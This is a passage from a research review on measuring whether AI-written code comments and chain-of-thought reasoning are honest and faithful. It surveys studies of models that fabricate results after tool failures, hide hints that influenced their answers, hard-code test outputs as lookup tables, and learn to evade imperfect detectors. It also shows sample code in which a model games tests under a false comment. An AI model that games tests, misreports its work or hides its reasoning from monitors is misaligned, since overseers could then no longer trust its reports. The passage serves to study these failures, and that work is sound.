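Both versions of the task must therefore make the failure equally visible. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools failed to return a value. The agents stated a value anyway, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure, and when it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. For `top_scores`, the researcher could show the model the output `[7, 8,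 9]` in both versions before asking for the docstring.

*Truthgate* (2026) tried this kind of design on completion reports in a small pilot. It gave Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, coding tasks that it could not complete because two tests contradicted each other. The model never hid the failure in 36 runs under three prompts, which puts the true rate of hiding it below about 8%. When the prompt said to report tests that could not pass, the model did so in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, and with higher stakes in half of the runs, it reported the task as done in 4 of 12 but disclosed the problem. Two of those four runs were high-stakes, so there was no sign that pressure mattered. One small model on toy tasks is too little to settle the question, and the pilot's limits led the researchers to move to larger models.

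### Vague and missing comments

A model can avoid false claims by making hardly any. If the docstring of `top_scores` read "Process the scores", no detector could find a false claim in it. The measure therefore needs a second number, the count of informative true claims in each comment.

One way to count them is to list in advance the facts that a user of the function would need. For `top_scores`, these might be which scores it returns, their order, and the result for an empty list. Three possible comments then get different results:

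| Comment | True | False | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three highest scores, largest first; an empty list if there are none | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The three highest scores, smallest first; an empty list if there are none | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Some scores, possibly in some order | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Yang and colleagues propose the same comparison for work reports. An evaluation would keep the record of the work fixed and compare an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one, a chart button. A faithful correction keeps the other six and names the one it missed. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the falsehood but also hide work the agent had done.

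MASK's honesty score combines honest and evasive answers, because it is one minus the share of lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest share of lies in the main comparison, at 26.6%. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude's results were evasions, refusals or cases with no settled belief. Ren and colleagues report these separately.

Models can make fewer false claims and still give useful responses. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, and scored both false claims of success and useful responses. Models made far fewer false claims under a policy that required structured reporting of the evidence, and the share of useful responses stayed high.

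### Training against the detector

The measure becomes less reliable once a company trains a model to lower it. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output. The assurances raised its scores from judges without making the simulation more accurate.

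In the CASCADE-like example, 118 of 1,000 comments are false and the detector catches 25 of them. Suppose training eliminates those 25 errors and changes nothing else. The flag rate falls to about 3.6%, all of it false alarms, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of zero. But 93 comments, or 9.3%, are still false, and the detector catches none of them. This can happen without the model learning to deceive anyone, because training removed only the errors the detector could find. A new hand-checked sample would reveal the problem, so researchers should take one after every round of training and keep its labels out of the training data.

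Rewarding agreement between comment and code has a related weakness, since a model can earn the reward with trivial solutions. For `top_scores`, it could correct the docstring or reverse the list, but it could also delete the docstring or write a function that does almost nothing and describe it accurately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour match that behaviour, but for this reason they recommend combining this goal with an ordinary task objective.

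## What comment checking can and cannot say about chain-of-thought faithfulness

Even when measured well, the rate of false comments shows only how accurate a model's output is. Researchers use other tests for process faithfulness, which is whether the model's chain of thought reflects what led it to write the code.

Whether chains of thought are faithful matters because many people already read them as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 do so.

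### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed an answer to an authority figure, or arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the cause. In one case, the prompt suggested that the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was implausible. The model agreed, and its stated reason was that the phrase is uncommon in soccer.

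In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The prompts contained hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or fake metadata containing the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. In a more worrying group of prompts, such as one that offered the answer through unauthorised access to a system, Claude's reasoning was faithful 41% of the time and R1's 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

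Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that had been hinted at. The models learned to choose it in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued at length that the wrong answer was right. This experiment is more relevant to code, because training on test results can also reward a program that passes the tests without working.

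Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge using a hint. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

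Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. But the gap may exist because final answers are shorter, and a keyword in the reasoning may only show that the model read the hint. Either way, the text a user receives, which includes code comments, can omit something that the chain of thought contains.

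### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

The other main approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

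In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, so the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning.

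| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer whatever happened to its reasoning, so it may have settled on the answer before it wrote anything. On algebra, it relied heavily on the written reasoning. A model's dependence on its reasoning therefore varies with the task, and a single overall score would hide this.

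Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted longer passages of flawed reasoning at the start of the chain of thought in 12 open models, so that each model continued the passage as its own. Suppose the task is to write `top_scores`, the function from earlier that returns the three highest scores, and the planted passage claims that Python's `sorted` puts the largest number first. The model could follow the claim and return `sorted(scores)[:3]`, which gives the three lowest scores. It could point out the error and return `sorted(scores)[-3:]`. It could also return `sorted(scores)[-3:]` with no explanation, although its reasoning so far supports the other version. Han and colleagues call this last case a "silent correction" and count it as unfaithful.

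By their definition, the models were faithful in 50.3% of cases overall. Of the seven tasks, code generation scored lowest, at 24.2%, followed by mathematics at 28.1%, and legal questions scored highest, at 70.2%. Han and colleagues suggest that a model working on code or mathematics has little choice but to repair an error, whereas it can continue a legal argument from a doubtful premise.

Two features of the scoring make the figure for code hard to interpret. First, a case counts as faithful only if the planted passage changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer, so a model fails even if it openly identifies the error and returns to its original answer. This rule can't explain most of the failures, because the most common failure was a break in the logic after the planted passage. Second, the scoring of these breaks is crude for code, because Han and colleagues classify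 a program as "correct" or "incorrect" by running the public tests, without checking whether it implements the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a program with a missing import, the program fails the tests and appears to contradict the reasoning.

The comparison of training methods is more informative because both methods are scored the same way. Adding reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning of this kind typically rewards a correct final answer, whether or not the reasoning leads to it. After Han and colleagues controlled for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 and not statistically significant.

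### What a failed test means

Corruption tests can penalize a model for answering correctly. Suppose we ask a model for 12 × 12 and insert "12 × 12 = 124" into its reasoning. If it answers 144, the test marks it down for ignoring the inserted text. To pass, it would have to give a wrong answer to a question it can easily answer correctly, because of a sentence it would never have written. Truncation tests have a similar problem with easy questions. A model that can answer immediately may still write an accurate account of the calculation, and cutting that account short will not change the answer.

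Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They also found, according to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. Larger models find more of the questions easy, so the fact that they depend less on their reasoning doesn't imply that they conceal more.

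*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) raises a different objection to hint tests, arguing that they confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few paragraphs, so it always leaves something out. In some of the models tested, more than half of the chains that hint tests classed as unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

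The distinction resembles the one between comments that under-promise and comments that are false. A chain of thought that omits the professor's opinion is incomplete, while one that attributes the answer to a fact about soccer, when the hint decided it, misstates the cause. The objection is therefore persuasive for plain omissions but weaker for the invented arguments in Anthropic's reward experiment. Even so, an omission can matter a great deal to someone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a model cheated.

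The most thorough reply to the hint tests is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noticed that Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without written reasoning, so it wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a code change, which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

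Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the model's reasoning and answer, without the original prompt, and judge whether the model had used a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2% of those without one. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, so a model's reasoning can reveal a shortcut even when the model never mentions it.

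METR's standard is deliberately lenient. For the clue "7 + 8 * 2", METR would accept reasoning in which the model claims to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, because all the steps are there even though the dream is false. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed to, even with complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which could have made them more open about doing so. However, trying other prompts to elicit concealment did not change the overall result.

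These results are reassuring about work that a model can't do without writing it down, but less so about much code, because hard-coding a test's expected output and writing a one-line comment about it both take very little thought.

Part of the dispute arises because the tests measure different things. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they are:

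```text
Sufficiency:    H(A | C) is low
Completeness:   I(P; A | C) is close to 0
Necessity:      changing C changes A
```

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading only the reasoning. I(P; A | C) is how much also reading the prompt would reduce that uncertainty. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer violates completeness, while truncating or corrupting the reasoning tests necessity. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

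Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked the models' access to their own reasoning, Qwen's answers changed less than DeepSeek's, so the model that acknowledged the hint more often looked less faithful by that measure. Jia and colleagues conclude that the blocking measure is unreliable. Another possible explanation is that Qwen reported the hint accurately but didn't need its reasoning to follow it.

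### Four combinations of comment and reasoning

A comment check and a faithfulness test can give any combination of results. Suppose a user asks for a function that tests whether a number is prime, and the prompt includes tests for 7, 8 and 11. The model notices that it can pass them by returning true only for 7 and 11, so it writes a function that does that. The code and the real reason for it are the same in every cell of this table, and only the comment and the chain of thought differ.

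| | Reasoning gives the real reason | Reasoning leaves out the real reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Comment is true** | `return n in (7, 11)  # True only for 7 and 11`<br>Reasoning: "The tests only need these two." | `return n in (7, 11)  # True only for 7 and 11`<br>Reasoning: "The user only works with small numbers." |
| **Comment is false** | `return n in (7, 11)  # True if n is prime`<br>Reasoning: "The tests only need these two." | `return n in (7, 11)  # True if n is prime`<br>Reasoning: "I will try dividing by every smaller number." |

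Calling the function with 13 shows that the comment is false in both cells of the bottom row, since 13 is prime and the function returns `False`. No call can distinguish the left column from the right, because the code is the same in both. Removing the three examples from the prompt could show that they determined the code, but not whether the comment is true.

The top right cell is the biggest problem for using comments to measure honesty, because the comment is accurate and would pass every detector even though the stated reason is invented. The bottom left cell includes both innocent and deceptive cases. In an innocent case, a model might reason candidly about putting the largest score first, make a mistake in the code, and leave a comment that describes the plan.

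Accurate comments don't guarantee a faithful chain of thought, or the reverse, but the two might still be correlated. If models that misdescribe their code also tend to hide their reasons, a high rate of false comments would be a useful warning. Testing this would require checking both the comments and the chain of thought for the same functions, with enough examples of all four combinations of results. No published study seems to have done this.

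### A lookup table and the reasoning before it

The code-repair experiment by Jia and colleagues comes closest to the table. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, faulty programs from programming contests along with some tests, and its reward depended on whether its repaired programs passed these visible tests. The model soon learned to pass nearly all of them, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. In many cases it had written a lookup table, a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output.

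In their printed example, the program should determine whether a small grid of symbols occurs inside a larger one, and the prompt explicitly forbids a lookup table. After ordinary training, the model's reasoning complained about empty lists and similar cases 11 times, then recommended sliding a window across the grid. The delivered program contained no sliding window:

```python
def solve(lines):
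    if lines == CASE_1: return 'Yes'
    if lines == CASE_2: return 'No'
    ...
```

Nobody reading the reasoning would have expected this program. After ordinary training, the model's reasoning almost never revealed a lookup table.

Jia and colleagues then changed how the model learned from the same answers and rewards. The most stable method, which they call CoT Gradient, lets only the network's activity on the chain of thought contribute directly to each update. Another stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the update is calculated, so the model has to rely more on its reasoning. With both methods, the model still cheated, but it usually wrote the lookup table in its chain of thought first. A milder variant, which blocked only the learning signal from answer to prompt, made little difference. The results were similar for a 12-billion-parameter model.

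Training therefore affected whether the reasoning disclosed the shortcut, largely independently of whether the model took it. But the disclosure was limited, because the main measure counts reasoning as open if it contains the code of a lookup table. In all three printed examples that count as open, the model introduces the table as "a corrected version" of the program, so the reader can see the cheating in the code even though the surrounding text misdescribes it. A language model that looked for explicit signs of the strategy ranked the methods similarly, which supports the main finding, though a draft of the table is itself such a sign.

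Jia and colleagues give no count of comments in the delivered programs. Adding one would be simple, because every program with a lookup table has a known shortcut and a chain of thought that either shows it or doesn't. The programs could then fill all four cells of the table above. If CoT Gradient made the reasoning more open but left the comments as misleading as before, that would be good evidence that the two can change separately.

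### Whether the code follows the reasoning

A simpler question is whether the code implements the plan in the chain of thought. Code can depart from that plan even when no one has planted a hint or error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, collected 1,023 programs and the reasoning that preceded them, written by DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. When the reasoning was correct, 18.5% of the programs still contained errors, mainly because the model had not followed its own steps.

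Conversely, 11.9% of the 210 programs that passed their tests, or about 25, followed reasoning that contained a mistake. Zhang and colleagues think the models used their general knowledge to repair the flawed step while writing the code. Silent corrections like those in *RFEval* can therefore arise without planted text.

Zhang and colleagues graded whether the reasoning was right for the task, not whether it caused the code. A model could write a sound plan and then produce the matching program from memory without using the plan, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of faithfulness. A clear disagreement shows that the plan did not fully determine the code.

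In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check whether programs implement the plans written before them, but only to prepare test data consisting of pairs of good and bad reasoning about the same programming problem. They discarded programs that GPT-4o judged did not implement their plans. Two people then checked the remaining examples, with a kappa of 0.77, which left 219 pairs.

The training method in the same work uses a different check. For each answer, the model receives this reward:

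```text
reward = format + tests + (tests × quality of reasoning)
```

`format` is 1 if the answer has the required layout, `tests` is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and a separate model scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1. Fan and colleagues call the method "consistency-gated", but the scoring model is given only the problem and the reasoning, not the program. If the reasoning describes one algorithm very well and the program correctly uses another, the model can still earn the full reward. The method does produce better programs, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.4% to 58.5%, but this doesn't show that the programs match the reasoning more often.

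One way to guarantee a link is to make the reasoning itself executable. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues (2023) in which a model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and running the program produces the answer. The guarantee covers the calculation but not the comments in it. In this made-up example, the answer is 30 whatever the comment says:

```python
# Three boxes hold 12 eggs each.
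eggs = 3 * 10
```

The program is a faithful account of how the computer reached 30. Python ignored the comment, so the comment can still describe that calculation incorrectly. Running the program also doesn't show why the model wrote 10 instead of 12. The method shifts the question of faithfulness from the answer to the translation. As Young notes, the method also can't be used for open-ended reasoning, which has no such translation.

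### Editing a comment before the code exists

A comment that a model writes before the code has much in common with a chain of thought, because the model reads it while writing what follows. Researchers can therefore test it in the way that Lanham and colleagues tested reasoning. Suppose a user asks for the three highest scores without specifying an order, and the model begins with a docstring that promises the largest first. The researcher changes one phrase and has the model write the body:

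```python
def top_scores(scores):
    """Return the three highest scores, smallest first."""
```

Calling the finished function with `[5, 9, 7, 8]` shows whether the code follows the edit. If the result changes from `[9, 8, 7]` to `[7, 8, 9]`, the docstring influenced the code. If it stays at `[9, 8, 7]`, the edit did not affect the order, and the file now contains a false comment. The researcher should repeat both versions many times, because the order may vary between runs even with the same docstring.

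The nearest published experiment is the one by Pan and colleagues, who placed a stronger model's comments, with or without a single error, at the start of a weaker model's answer. These are the shares of problems solved, as percentages:

| Model | No added comment | Correct comment | Comment with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 70.8 | 48.2 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9 | 58.3 | 41.9 |
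| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4 | 52.3 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.3 | 85.2 | 74.2 |

Pan and colleagues measured whether the programs passed their tests, not whether they followed the comment. But the last column shows that between 28% and 74% of the programs passed, and almost none would have if the models had always implemented the altered comment and the error had always broken the program. Some of the errors may have been harmless, since two algorithms can solve the same problem. In the other passing programs, the model must have departed from the comment and written correct code beneath a false description. Comparing the passing programs with their comments would show how often each happened.

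In the same experiment, shuffling the lines of a correct comment preserved about 68% of its benefit, so the models seem to treat the lines mostly as separate hints rather than as a sequence of steps. Comments written for a different problem hurt performance more than random text of the same length, which suggests that the models use the content of comments. In tests on real Java projects, the models succeeded with the correct comment but failed with a comment for another task in 75 cases, and the reverse happened in 9.

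Pan and colleagues also told 14 models to write no comments at all, which is comparable to removing the whole chain of thought. Four models solved significantly fewer problems. The largest drop was 14.5 percentage points, for Gemma, which normally writes a long comment before its code. The other ten showed no significant change, so their comments may mostly record decisions the models would have made anyway. Such comments could still be accurate, even if they did not guide the code.

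Even a perfect version of the `top_scores` experiment would show only that editing a docstring can change the code the model writes. It would not show why the model chose the order in the original run. The model may have decided on the order before it wrote the docstring, and that decision may have produced both the docstring and the code.

### Faithfulness as self-consistency

Pres and colleagues propose a way around the hidden computation. They treat faithfulness as a form of self-consistency, in which what a model writes about its behaviour has to agree with how it behaves on related prompts. For a chain of thought, the researcher looks for the factors that the model described as decisive, changes them in the prompt, and asks again. A consistency function then scores the pair of answers:

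```text
score =  0   if the reasoning explains the difference between the two cases
score = −1   otherwise
```

Changing the prompt is a good way to test comments that explain a choice. Suppose a model writes "Use a set because the list may hold millions of items". A set is a data structure that allows fast searches, and the code shows whether the model used one. To test the stated reason, the researcher changes the prompt so that the list never has more than five items. If the model still uses a set, the length of the list was probably not decisive, even though the comment correctly says that the code uses a set. This test requires a second prompt and a second program, while an ordinary comment check requires only the code.

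The proposal has the advantage of requiring no access to the model's internals. It also replaces a vague question about the model's real reasons with a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, and it provides a training signal.

But checking a model against its own behaviour is less reliable than checking a comment against code. A program stays the same while we test it, and one call can refute a claim about it. A model's response to an edited prompt may change by chance, or because of a feature of the edit other than the one being tested. Someone also has to judge whether the reasoning explains the difference. Pres and colleagues suggest using language models as judges, arguing that judging consistency is easier than producing it. Tests on code comments give some reason to doubt such judges, since GPT-4.1-mini often changed its verdict when researchers reversed the question.

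A model can also be consistent and still behave badly. For example, a model that always defers to the user and accurately describes itself as deferential is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues cite work in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

An explanation can correctly predict how the program will change and still be incomplete. Suppose a comment says the model used a set because the list is long, but the model does this only when the user's existing code also contains sets. Shortening the list changes the program as the comment predicts, so the comment passes the check even though it omits the influence of the existing code. To find that influence, a researcher would have to keep the list long and remove the sets from the existing code. This is effectively a hint test, and it requires the researcher to suspect the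 right influence in advance.
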